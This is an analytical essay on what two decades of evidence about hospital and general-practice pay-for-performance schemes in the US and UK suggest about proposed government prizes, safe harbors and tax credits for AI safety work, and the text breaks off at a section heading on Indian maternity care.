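# What pay-for-performance schemes in healthcare teach about subsidizing AI safety

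## How hospitals are paid for quality, and what is proposed for AI safety

Pay-for-performance schemes pay hospitals and doctors more or less depending on how they score on stated measures of quality. Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly serves people aged 65 and over, first tried this on a large group of hospitals in 2003. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) introduced it for general practitioners in 2004. Researchers have studied the results ever since. Some legal scholars and advocacy groups now want governments to reward companies that develop AI in related ways, with prizes for safety work, protection from some lawsuits, and tax credits for safety research.

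### What payment per stay leaves out

Medicare pays for most hospital stays at a rate it sets in advance. *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a primer from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains how the rate is calculated. Medicare assigns each stay to one of 772 groups by diagnosis and treatment, and gives each group a weight for its expected cost. It multiplies the weight by a base rate, which was $6,753 for operating costs in fiscal year 2026. It then adjusts the payment for local wages, for teaching hospitals, for hospitals with many poor patients and for a few other factors.

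That calculation does not include the quality of treatment. A hospital that fails to give aspirin after a heart attack receives the same payment as one that gives it. Poor care can bring in more money, since a complication during the stay can move the patient into a group with a higher weight, and a patient who is sent home too early and returns two weeks later brings a second payment. Many doctors earn a fee for each service, which also doesn't depend on quality and encourages them to provide more services. Pay-for-performance was supposed to correct this. Harvard Magazine's *Are Hospital Pay-for-Performance Programs Failing?* describes its logic as paying for how well patients do rather than for the number of services.

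In practice it is a correction at the edges. Medicare still pays by the stay and then adds or subtracts a few percent.

Medicare also has a weaker scheme called pay-for-reporting. Hospitals that do not submit their quality data lose a quarter of the yearly update to their rates, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, their rates rise by 1.5 percent instead of 2.3 percent, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary for hospital finance staff. A hospital's quality scores do not affect this update. Several of the AI proposals look more like pay-for-reporting than pay-for-performance.

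### What a quality score contains

Medicare's first large hospital trial, the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, used 34 measures, which are listed in CMS's *Evaluation of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2009). Twenty-seven were process measures, which record whether staff took a recommended action, such as giving aspirin within 24 hours to a patient who arrives with a heart attack. The score is the share of eligible patients who got the recommended care, so patients for whom aspirin would be dangerous are not counted. The other seven were outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient, such as death in hospital after a heart attack or bypass operation, or readmission within 30 days of a hip or knee replacement.

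Outcome scores, unlike most process scores, need risk adjustment, which corrects for how sick the patients were to begin with. Without it, a hospital with sicker patients would score worse even if its care were excellent, because more of them would die. The Premier demonstration divided the share of patients who avoided the bad event by the share predicted from their risk factors. As an invented example, suppose 90 percent of one hospital's heart attack patients survive, when their condition on arrival predicted 88 percent. Its index is 90/88, or about 1.02. At a second hospital with healthier patients, 93 percent survive when 95 percent were predicted to, so its index is about 0.98, lower than the first hospital's despite the higher survival rate.

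Medicare's current readmission measures follow the same logic but use a more complex statistical model. The model estimates a hospital's readmissions from its record and its patients, then divides that by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. The model's designers choose which factors to include. HFMA notes that a new measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adjusts for age, other illnesses and frailty, but not for complications that arise during the first stay. This is presumably because the hospital may have caused them, and adjusting for them would excuse it.

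### The six programs

**The Premier demonstration** ran from October 2003 to September 2009. Premier, a purchasing company owned by hospitals, invited about 444 hospitals that already used its reporting system, and 278 joined. They were scored in five clinical areas: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement. In each area, the top tenth of hospitals received a bonus of 2 percent of their basic Medicare payments for those patients, and the next tenth received 1 percent. From the third year, hospitals paid a penalty if their scores would have put them in the bottom fifth in the first year. The sums were small. CMS counted $24.6 million in bonuses and less than $104,000 in penalties over the first three years. In the third year, 112 hospitals shared about $7 million, an average of some $63,000 each. Bonuses over five years came to $48 million, according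 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Results of CMS’ Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration*.

**Hospital Value-Based Purchasing** took the idea nationwide in 2012, under the Affordable Care Act. Medicare withholds 2 percent of every participating hospital's base payments and redistributes all of it according to score. A hospital may get back less than was withheld, the same, or more, as CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* explains. The score now covers deaths within 30 days for five conditions and procedures, complications after joint replacement, infections caught in hospital, sepsis treatment, a patient survey, and Medicare's spending per patient. On each measure, a hospital earns points for its level of performance or its improvement over its own past, whichever gives more. For fiscal 2027 the pool is about $1.9 billion across 2,448 hospitals, and HFMA reports an estimate that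 just under 52 percent of them will get back more than was withheld.

**The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program** has only penalties. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments by up to 3 percent to hospitals whose patients return unexpectedly often within 30 days after treatment for any of six conditions and procedures. Since fiscal 2019, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients poor enough to also qualify for Medicaid. Most hospitals are penalized, including an estimated 2,358 of 2,832 in fiscal 2027, with an average loss of 0.48 percent of their payments.

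**The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program** began in October 2014 and takes 1 percent of inpatient payments from the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. Its six measures are five infection rates and a composite of other safety failures. For fiscal 2027, the worst quarter is 721 of 2,891 hospitals. Because the penalty depends on rank, a quarter of hospitals will lose the 1 percent even in a year when every hospital improves.

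A hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare inpatient payments has about $6 million at risk if it does as badly as possible in all three national programs. The figure is approximate because the three percentages apply to slightly different bases. Hardly any hospital loses close to that much. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* (Waters, Burns and colleagues, 2022) reports $956 million in penalties in 2019, the most recent total it gives, on top of the 2 percent that Medicare withheld for value-based purchasing.

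**Advancing Quality**, an English adaptation of the Premier demonstration, started in the North West of England in October 2008, and all 24 eligible hospital trusts joined. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* describes 25 process measures and three outcome measures, covering much the same conditions as Premier. In the first year, the top quarter of hospitals earned a 4 percent bonus on top of the usual payment and the next quarter earned 2 percent, so half the hospitals received a bonus, at double Premier's rates.

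**The Quality and Outcomes Framework**, for general practices across the UK, is a much larger scheme. When it began in April 2004, it had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 percent of practice income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). Doctors typically own their practices, which are small businesses, so the money reached the people doing the work fairly directly. Some indicators recorded simple actions, such as taking a patient's blood pressure, and others recorded results, such as bringing it under control. The share of income at stake has since shrunk. The NHS dropped many indicators in March 2014, and Scotland left the framework in March 2016, which gave researchers a rare chance to see what happens when the payments stop.

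Medicare keeps revising its three national programs. Its 2025 rule removed the health equity adjustment from value-based purchasing, according to WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Final Rule*. The adjustment was a set of bonus points for hospitals that score well while treating many poor patients. Changes made the same year added patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members, to the readmission scores from fiscal 2027, and shortened the scoring period from three years to two.

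The July 2026 rule makes the same two changes to the death-rate measures in value-based purchasing, starting in fiscal 2032. It also adds sepsis to the readmission penalties from fiscal 2030. For two years before that, each hospital will see privately how much it would have lost. According to HFMA, the sepsis measure is estimated to cost hospitals anywhere from nothing to $170 million. The rule leaves the program for hospital-acquired conditions unchanged.

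### How researchers estimate what the money did

Scores in the Premier hospitals rose during the demonstration, but hospitals elsewhere were improving too, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the bonuses worked. Researchers mostly rely on two study designs to separate a program's effect from other influences.

Difference-in-differences compares the change among providers who could earn the money with the change among similar providers who could not. If paid hospitals go from 80 to 90 on some measure while unpaid hospitals go from 80 to 87, the estimated effect is 3 points, not 10. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the payment. That assumption is less likely to hold when hospitals volunteer, since the volunteers may have been readier to improve.

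When a program covers a whole country, there is no unpaid group for comparison, so researchers use interrupted time series, which compares results after the policy with a projection of the earlier trend. Suppose a score had been rising by 2 points a year and stood at 80 when payments began. If it reaches 88 a year later, the estimated effect is 6 points, because the trend would have given 82. If it then stays at 88, the effect after three years is only 2 points, because the trend would have reached 86. Ho and colleagues used this method on the UK framework and required at least three measurements both before and after the change. The method's weakness is that it counts the effects of anything else that happened at the same time as part of the policy's effect. When Scotland left the framework, researchers could use a stronger version that compared it with England, where the payments continued.

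Either method relies on the recorded score, which can rise while care stays the same. Providers may raise the score without raising quality (gaming), for instance by coding patients as sicker than they are. Selection, a change in who gets treated, scored or enrolled, can also alter the results without changing the care. Scores can also improve by chance. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean), so a hospital penalized for its worst year will often look as though the penalty caused the improvement. Payment may also affect work outside the score. Crowd-out is a fall in unpaid or unmeasured work because effort moves to what earns money, while spillover is a gain in unmeasured work because it shares staff or habits with the paid work.

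### What an AI safety benchmark is

The nearest thing to a hospital quality score in AI is a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests used to score a model on some safety property. A benchmark for refusing dangerous requests might include a message asking for step-by-step instructions for building a pipe bomb. A person or another AI model reads the reply and marks it as a pass if the model declined and a fail if it gave usable instructions. The score is the percentage of passes across several hundred such items. A model that refused everything would get full marks on these items, so a careful test also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and takes points off for refusing them.

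A safety benchmark is closest to a hospital process measure, since it records whether the model did the recommended thing, not whether anyone was harmed. But hospitals' aspirin scores come from real patients, whereas a benchmark is more like grading a hospital on how it treats actors pretending to have heart attacks. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) also points to studies in which safety benchmark scores rise and fall with the model's general ability, so a developer could look safer merely by building a more capable system. Hospital scores can be adjusted for how sick the patients are, but AI benchmarks have no settled way to adjust for capability.

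### Three rewards for AI developers

Prizes reward whoever does best. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for breakthrough safety research, given to perhaps three organizations a year on condition that they publish some of their methods. Arbel also proposes a public leaderboard of who solves recognized safety problems first. The leaderboard would be tied closely to test results, while the medal would depend on a judgment of the research. A cash prize for the highest benchmark score would be tied even more closely to test results, and would closely resemble Premier's bonus for the top tenth of hospitals.

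A safe harbor is a rule that shields a company from some legal liability if it meets stated conditions. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes a version, promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, in which developers could choose to have an independent verification organization check their systems against a heightened standard of care, for example on children's safety. Developers that passed would gain some legal protection, which might be outright immunity or a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. A California bill along these lines, SB 813, stalled in 2025. Protection would depend on passing the verifier's check, which might involve benchmarks, an inspection of procedures and documents, or both, so the link to a test score is indirect.

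Tax incentives need not depend on measured results at all. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose a credit for safety research, modeled partly on the US credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. A developer would earn it by spending money on qualifying work, regardless of how its models then scored. Arbel also suggests a credit for customers who buy certified AI services. Much like a safe harbor, this credit would depend on certification.

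Most current proposals reward certification, disclosure or spending, and only some rest on benchmark targets. In Arbel's package, for example, only the leaderboard depends directly on solving set problems. The hospital evidence on how providers respond to scores applies most directly to rewards like the leaderboard and to any certificate with a numerical pass mark. It applies less directly to a spending credit, where a developer could inflate the spending it labels as safety research.

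### Where hospitals and AI developers differ

Medicare paid for 6.5 million inpatient stays at 3,095 hospitals in 2024, according to HFMA's *MedPAC December 2025 Public Meeting Summary* (2025). There are only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the way hospitals are paid for quality depends on there being many of them. Medicare can rank hospitals by tenths or quarters and compare each with peers that treat similar patients, and researchers can look for similar hospitals outside a payment scheme to compare with those in it. If the worst-quarter rule were applied to eight AI companies, it would penalize two of them every year, perhaps over a difference that would disappear if the test were rerun.

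Outcomes are also frequent in hospitals, and Medicare avoids relying on them when there are too few cases. The Premier demonstration excluded hospitals with fewer than 30 cases in a clinical area from that area's ranking, and the readmissions program requires at least 25 cases for a measure. Waiting for 25 AI catastrophes is not an option, so a reward for preventing the worst harms has to be based on something that comes earlier, such as a test result or a safety procedure, with little chance of checking later whether it predicted the harm. Lesser AI harms occur often enough to count, but someone would have to build a system for counting them. Medicare can track readmissions and deaths using the bills hospitals submit for each stay, but AI developers send no comparable records to anyone.

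Traditional Medicare and its patients spent $185 billion on hospital services in 2024, according to MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026). Medicare can withhold 2 percent of payments it would make anyway and return the money to hospitals according to their quality scores, at no extra cost to the budget. It is such a large purchaser that few hospitals could afford to leave the program. AI developers sell mostly to private customers, so a government that wants to reward them has to find new money, give up tax revenue, limit the rights of people who might sue, or favor certain suppliers in its own purchasing. Under most of the proposals, a developer that dislikes the terms can choose not to participate.

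The last difference is how long a measure stays useful. Hospital measures lose their usefulness over years. The Premier hospitals were already giving aspirin on arrival to 93.7 percent of eligible heart attack patients in the first quarter of the demonstration, and to about 98 percent three years later, which leaves little to pay for. A safety test can saturate in months, as new models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Arbel suggests updating certification requirements every six or twelve months for this sort of reason. Medicare's process is much slower. The revised death-rate measures in its July 2026 rule will cover patients who enter hospital between July 2028 and June 2030, and will first affect payments in October 2031.

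## Judging whether payment will change anything

Someone designing a reward first has to judge whether the money will produce anything that would not have happened anyway. Researchers have studied this in hospitals and doctors' practices for about twenty years, with mostly discouraging results. Payments have tended to raise recorded scores by a few percentage points for a year or two, with larger gains on tasks that providers had been neglecting. There is much less evidence that payments reduced deaths.

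### Small bonuses in American hospitals

The first results from the Premier demonstration looked good. In a 2007 study (summarized in California Healthline's *Study*), researchers compared 207 Premier hospitals with 406 that were not eligible for bonuses. Every hospital in both groups was already publishing its quality data, so the comparison shows what payment added to public reporting. Over two years, scores rose in both groups, but more in the Premier hospitals. After adjusting for each hospital's starting score and other characteristics, the researchers attributed 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points of improvement to the payments.

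The Premier hospitals that started in the bottom fifth improved most, gaining 16.1 points, while those that started in the top fifth gained 1.9. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean, and some exists because a hospital that starts at 97 percent can gain only 3 points.

But Premier's payments did not appear to reduce deaths. In 2012 Ashish Jha and colleagues compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 that only reported their scores publicly, using records of more than six million patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass operations. At the start, according to HealthDay, 12.33 percent of Premier patients died within 30 days, against 12.40 percent elsewhere. The rate fell by 0.04 points a quarter in both groups. After six years it was 11.82 percent in the Premier hospitals and 11.74 percent in the others. Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance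 Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012) adds that Jha's team found no difference even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where Premier's measures included deaths. Hospitals with poor results at the start also improved no more than similar hospitals outside the scheme.

The two Premier findings are compatible. If a recommended treatment cuts a patient's risk of dying from 12 percent to 10 percent, and the bonus gets it to 4 more patients in every hundred, the overall death rate falls by 0.08 percentage points. Premier's death rate moved by one percentage point between the first two quarters of 2002, before any payments began, so nobody would notice a fall of 0.08. The bonus may have saved some lives without producing the visible fall in deaths that a designer might have hoped for.

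Medicare's nationwide program, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, has done no better. Jha told Harvard Magazine that a 2016 study found no meaningful effect on deaths for any condition it examined. Ryan, Dimick and colleagues studied the program's first four years and found, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017), that process scores and patients' ratings improved about as much at hospitals outside the program as at those in it. Deaths among pneumonia patients fell at participating hospitals, but deaths from heart attack and heart failure did not, and one good result out of three could easily be chance.

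These studies had trouble finding a fair comparison because the program covers nearly every ordinary hospital. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* (Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier researchers used rural hospitals with fewer than 25 beds, or hospitals in Maryland, where the state ran its own similar incentives. If Maryland's incentives worked, they would hide the effect of Medicare's.

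Waters and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing trends over time. They looked at Medicare's three hospital programs together, in 14 states from 2007 to 2016, and compared the year before Medicare announced each measure with the year after it took effect. Of 13 safety measures, five improved relative to the earlier trend, five got worse and three showed no clear change. The results for deaths looked worse. Before the announcement, deaths among pneumonia patients had been falling each year by 5.5 per thousand, and afterward they rose by 1.4 per thousand.

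Something other than the payments probably caused that slowdown, because deaths from stroke, which the programs did not cover, also stopped falling quickly, and the pattern was much the same among patients whom Medicare did not insure. Still, if the programs had a large benefit, it is hard to see in these death rates.

### An English success that faded

Advancing Quality, the English version of Premier, is the most encouraging hospital case. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) compared 134,435 patients with pneumonia, heart failure or heart attacks at the 24 participating hospitals with 722,139 patients at 132 hospitals elsewhere in England. It covered the 18 months before and the 18 months after the scheme began.

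Deaths fell by 1.3 percentage points more in the participating hospitals, a relative reduction of 6 percent. Most of the gain was in pneumonia, where deaths fell by 1.9 points. The fall was 0.6 points each for heart attack and heart failure, according to Cardiovascular Business. MDedge's *Making P4P Work* reports the researchers' total of 890 fewer deaths among 70,644 patients, and notes that deaths from six conditions outside the scheme did not fall in the same way. This comparison helps rule out a general improvement in the region's hospitals, which would have reduced deaths from those conditions too.

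Søren Kristensen, Sutton and others studied the same hospitals again in 2014. After 42 months, the advantage had shrunk to 0.1 points, with a margin of error from a benefit of 0.6 to a harm of 0.3. The participating hospitals had kept their gains, but hospitals elsewhere had caught up. *Pay-for-performance model sputters over long term*, in Cardiovascular Business, reports that deaths from heart attack fell by 2.3 percent at these other hospitals without any payment.

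This has several possible explanations. The first result may have been partly luck. The scheme also switched from bonuses to fines partway through, which Kristensen suggested as a possible cause. Or the money may have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway, in which case it still saved lives in the meantime. The later study also found that, over the longer period, deaths from conditions outside the scheme fell by 1.2 points more in the participating hospitals than elsewhere. If staff applied their new habits to other patients too, comparing hospitals only on the conditions in the scheme would miss part of the benefit.

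### What a fifth of a doctor's income bought

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework is a better test of what large payments can do, because it initially supplied 20 to 25 percent of a general practice's income. Ho and colleagues gathered 30 studies of it. Eleven had enough measurements before and after a change to estimate a trend. Those eleven covered 83 indicators that the scheme started paying for, 31 that it stopped paying for and 19 that it never paid for.

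A year after payment began, the median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above the level projected from its earlier trend, and 74 of the 83 had improved. After three years the median gain was 0.7 points, and only 40 of 72 indicators were still above trend. Results differed widely between kinds of work, as this table shows in percentage points above or below trend.

| Kind of indicator | 1 year after payment began | 3 years after | 1 year after payment ended | 3 years after |
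|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, such as taking blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 | | |

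(For the last row, the clock starts when the framework began.)

Performance improved most on complex tasks. A doctor can take a patient's blood pressure during any visit, but screening diabetic patients' eyes or feet means keeping a list of them, calling them in and arranging the examination. Payment seems to have persuaded practices to set that up. Indicators that started with low scores also improved much more than those that started high. Where doctors were already doing the work, the money mostly paid them to continue. The correlation between an indicator's score before payment and its gain a year later was −0.77, which is very strong for this kind of research.

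The disappearance of the gains at three years is harder to interpret. Scores were already rising fast before the framework began, thanks to new clinical guidelines and other national efforts, and no score can exceed 100 percent. Ho and colleagues left out 11 indicators because their projected trend passed 100 percent by the third year. For other indicators the projection may have been too high, which would make the payments look less effective than they were. But the gains also faded for indicators that were still some way below 100 percent.

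Recorded quality fell by a median of 10.7 points within a year of the payments ending, which suggests that the money had not stopped working by the third year. Scores had been level beforehand, so this estimate did not depend on projecting a steep trend. Some indicators in this group differ from those in the first, but the pattern was similar for 14 matched sets, which gained 3.8 points a year after payment began and lost 3.9 a year after it ended.

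So the payments were sustaining practices' results, but it is less clear that they were sustaining care, since some of the effect was certainly on paperwork. The framework counted a missing blood pressure record as a failure to control blood pressure, so a practice could improve its result by recording more readings. The evidence on patients' health is mixed. Hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent fell by 2.7 percent relative to unrelated admissions in the first year and by 7.7 percent by the third, although other policies were also pushing them down. Deaths from the conditions covered fell no faster than in a matched group of other countries.

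Work outside the framework barely changed at first and was 1.9 points below trend after three years. That figure comes from a single study of 19 indicators, so it suggests a risk but is not a reliable estimate of its size.

### How an existing trend becomes a payment effect

Ho and colleagues note that weaker study designs typically find larger benefits, because they credit the payment with improvement that was already under way.

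Naci and Soumerai (2016), in *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies*, reproduce month-by-month figures from a study of 400,000 UK patients with high blood pressure, which make the error easy to see. The figures give the percentage of patients who began drug treatment. Averaged by year, they are:

| 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
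| 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

Payments began in April 2004, and their estimated effect on treatment is about zero. The treatment rate rose from 9.2 percent in 2003 to 10.3 percent in 2005, but it had already been rising by about 0.6 points a year. If that trend had continued from 2003, the rate would have reached roughly 10.5 percent in 2005, slightly more than it did. Someone who had only the figures for 2003 and 2005 might report that payment had increased treatment by more than a tenth.

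Some published evaluations relied on even less evidence. Naci and Soumerai describe one in which the share of diabetic patients reaching a cholesterol target rose from 47 percent in April 2004 to 64 percent in March 2005 and 71 percent in March 2006. The first measurement dates from the month the payments began, so we can't tell whether the share was already rising by 10 or 15 points a year.

A randomized trial avoids the problem, because the same trend affects both the paid and unpaid groups. In a trial at primary care practices in the northeastern US, doctors could earn up to $1,024 for each patient who reached a cholesterol target. Over a year, their patients' average level of LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, fell from 159.9 to 132.0 milligrams per deciliter. In the unpaid group it fell almost as much, from 161.5 to 136.4. The payments therefore accounted for at most about 3 of the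 28 milligrams, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the unpaid group, the large drop among the paid doctors' patients would have looked like strong evidence that the payments worked.

Other trials have found more benefit. Petersen and colleagues (2013) paid US doctors and practices for better care of high blood pressure. Ho and colleagues list this trial among those where care improved but the improvement did not last after the payments stopped. Bardach and colleagues (2013), who randomly assigned small practices in New York City, also found modest gains in some kinds of preventive care. The randomized evidence suggests that payment can improve care, but usually by only a few points, which is small enough for an ordinary trend to hide.

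Anyone evaluating an AI safety reward will face a much steeper trend. If a benchmark score has been rising by 15 points a year, a 15-point rise in the year of a prize is no evidence that the prize worked.

### Were the payments too small?

Many of the researchers who found little effect still think payment could work. Jha objects that Medicare put only about 2 percent of payments at stake and spread it over dozens of measures, some of them outside doctors' control. Jha would pay for three things instead of 35. Justin Dimick, one of the researchers on the 2017 study, told Michigan Medicine's *Study* that the measures were too complex and the money was probably too small to get hospital leaders' attention. Stephen Soumerai, however, doubts the basic idea, because doctors already want to care for their patients and, in Soumerai's view, financial rewards can distort that motive.

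Jha and Dimick have a strong case on American hospitals. The average winner of a Premier bonus received only tens of thousands of dollars. Under the national program, most hospitals gained or lost less than 0.5 percent of their Medicare payments each year, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. For a hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare inpatient payments, that is less than $500,000.

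Suppose the hospital spends $600,000 to raise its score by hiring five nurses and data staff at $120,000 each, including benefits. If this moves it from breaking even to a bonus of half a percent, it receives $500,000 and loses $100,000 overall. If this moves it from a penalty of half a percent to a bonus of the same size, it gains $1 million and comes out $400,000 ahead. But Medicare only redistributes a fixed pool, so that outcome depends on other hospitals not doing the same. Even the full $1 million swing, divided among 35 measures, comes to about $29,000 per measure. It makes sense that hospital officials told GAO the program had reinforced work already under way without leading to major changes.

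The money also arrives late, sometimes more than three years after the care it rewards. And the measures were rarely new. Nancy Foster of the AHA pointed out that hospitals had publicly reported most of them for several years before any money depended on them, so the hospitals had presumably already made the easier improvements.

Researchers have tested parts of this defense, including the idea that hospitals need longer to adapt. Healthcare Dive describes a study comparing 214 hospitals that had been in Premier since 2003 with 975 that joined only when the national program began in 2011. By the end of 2013, the early group had no significant advantage in process scores or deaths, despite its eight extra years of practice.

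Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a larger financial stake makes a penalty more effective, reasoning that a Medicare penalty matters more to a hospital that depends more on Medicare. They divided 1,902 hospitals into a group where Medicare patients filled 61 percent of bed days on average and a group where they filled 41 percent, then compared changes in death rates. The changes were slightly less favorable at the more dependent hospitals, by 0.03 points for heart attack, 0.04 for heart failure and 0.11 for pneumonia, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

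That study is careful, but it provides little evidence about large payments. The maximum penalty in 2016 was 1.75 percent of Medicare payments. If bed days are a fair guide to income, the more exposed hospitals could lose up to about 1.1 percent of their inpatient income, and the less exposed ones up to about 0.7 percent. The study shows that slightly increasing a small payment has no further effect, and Jha would presumably agree.

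England's scheme for specialized hospital services, such as treatment for rare cancers, is harder for the defenders to explain, because its designers tried to avoid underpaying. According to *Pay-for-Performance incentives for specialised services in England* (Feng, Kristensen and colleagues, 2023), the NHS set payments 25 percent above the typical cost of the work in the first year and 50 percent above it in the next two. It also declined to offer hospitals money for things they already did. The study evaluated ten of the scheme's 35 incentives, using 24 outcomes. Only one improved. The share of intensive care patients who left the unit within four hours of being ready rose about 7 percentage points, from 52 percent. Two outcomes got worse. With 24 tests, about one significant result would turn up by chance even if the payments did nothing.

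Hospitals still collected most of the money, earning 75 percent of the sum on offer in the first year and 92 percent in the second, partly because many payments rewarded steps such as setting up a team or a survey. In interviews, staff described long and unclear documents, targets that changed every year and contracts that arrived late. One NHS purchaser said that some hospitals had "just done it to tick a CQUIN box" (CQUIN is the scheme's acronym). Feng and colleagues suggest another explanation, which designers tend to overlook. Payments above the average cost may still have been below the cost of the next improvement, which can be much higher than the average when a ward has no spare doctors.

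The UK framework for general practice is the strongest evidence that small payments are not the whole problem. It was large, it paid people who owned their practices, and doctors broadly accepted its indicators. It got a bigger initial response than Premier, particularly on complex tasks that few practices were doing, so the defenders seem to be right that payments of that size get attention. But after the initial response, scores rose no faster than they had before the scheme. For a designer, the lesson is that a small reward will probably do nothing and a large one will probably work best on a neglected task that providers know how to do.

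### What a reward has to outweigh at an AI company

A hospital weighs its bonus against the cost of extra nurses. For a frontier developer, delaying a release may well be the most expensive safety measure. If it holds back a new model for another month of testing, it loses a month of that model's sales while its competitors keep selling theirs.

The healthcare percentages can be converted into days of a company's sales. Two percent of yearly revenue is about a week. Half a percent, the upper limit for most hospitals, is less than two days. The UK framework's 20 to 25 percent of income would be 73 to 91 days.

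Lost revenue overstates the cost of a delay because the company keeps selling its older models and avoids the expense of running the new one. Suppose that a developer has sales of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and that a new model would raise sales by a fifth, with half of the extra revenue being profit. Each day of delay then costs $10 million, and a 30-day delay costs $300 million. The delay costs more if customers leave during it and don't come back.

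A $10 million prize covers one day of delay. A 25 percent tax credit on $200 million of safety research is worth $50 million, or five days, but the developer would collect it whether or not it delayed the model. A safe harbor is worth nothing to a company that expects never to have to pay damages. If the company instead sees a 5 percent chance of having to pay $4 billion, and the safe harbor would halve that chance, it is worth $100 million, or ten days.

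None of these would pay for the month. To buy it outright, a government would need about $300 million per developer for each release, or $4.5 billion a year if five developers each released three models. Rewards of the sizes in this example could more plausibly pay for cheaper things, such as giving outside testers access to a model, publishing test results, or running an additional evaluation alongside other launch preparations. The UK evidence on starting levels applies here. If four of five developers already publish their test results, a reward for publishing goes mostly to companies that would have done it for free, so it would help to count how many already do before setting the price.

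Customers could offer a larger reward than any of these prizes. If certification raised the same developer's sales by 1 percent, it would bring in $365 million a year, about $180 million of it profit. That would cover 18 days of delay, and unlike a fixed prize, the reward would grow with the company. Arbel's proposed tax credit for buyers of certified AI services would reward developers this way, as would a rule that government agencies buy only certified systems. Whether certification would shift that many purchases is unknown.

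## Choosing a measure that tracks harm

A government can waste a reward of the right size by paying for the wrong thing. It can pay for actions, such as giving aspirin or testing a model before release, or for results, such as fewer deaths. Providers control their own actions, but an action is only worth paying for if it leads to the result. Custers, Hurley and colleagues (2008), in *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care*, a guide for officials in Ontario, add that paying for activities might lock in existing practice. Paying for results leaves providers free to find better methods but exposes them to luck, because a doctor can do everything right and still lose the bonus when a patient dies.

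### How well hospital process scores predicted deaths

Hospitals that scored well on Medicare's early process measures had only slightly lower death rates, even though clinical studies supported most of those measures. *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten process scores with risk-adjusted death rates at 3,657 hospitals. For heart attacks, death rates at hospitals at the 75th percentile of scores were 0.6 percentage points lower within 30 days and 1.2 points lower within a year than at hospitals at the 25th percentile. The differences were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia.

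Ashish Jha and colleagues found 7 to 15 percent lower odds of death at high-scoring hospitals, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2007). If 12 percent of patients would otherwise die, that is a difference of about 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, so the two studies' results are fairly close, even though this one sounds stronger.

Even these small gaps overstate what a bonus could achieve. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, used clinical studies to calculate how much of the one-year gap in deaths the measured treatments could explain. For most heart attack measures, the actual gap was three times as large. Hospitals that score well are presumably also better at care that isn't measured. If the measured treatments account for a third of a 1.2-point gap, a bonus that raised weak hospitals' scores to the level of strong ones would reduce deaths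 by 0.4 points, unless it also improved the rest of their care. A score can therefore help patients choose a hospital even if it is a poor basis for bonuses.

Later work in the Netherlands found even less of a link. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) covered breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement at about 78 hospitals a year from 2011 to 2018. It tested 204 links between a hospital's results and its procedures or patient volume. Only 27 were statistically significant, and in 11 of those, better scores accompanied worse results. Changes within a hospital over time were no more closely linked. The sample was too small to detect weak links reliably, so some may exist.

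The treatments may still work. Salampessy and colleagues point out that a hospital with many surgical infections may respond by following the antibiotic rules more strictly, which would give it bad results and good process scores at the same time.

Sometimes the measure is flawed. *Hospital-level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* examines a US lung cancer measure that counts a hospital as compliant if certain patients do not have surgery as their first treatment. Patients who received no treatment, 16.4 percent of all those eligible, also counted as successes. Compliance with this measure was associated with markedly worse survival.

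### Paying for actions or results in Indian maternity care

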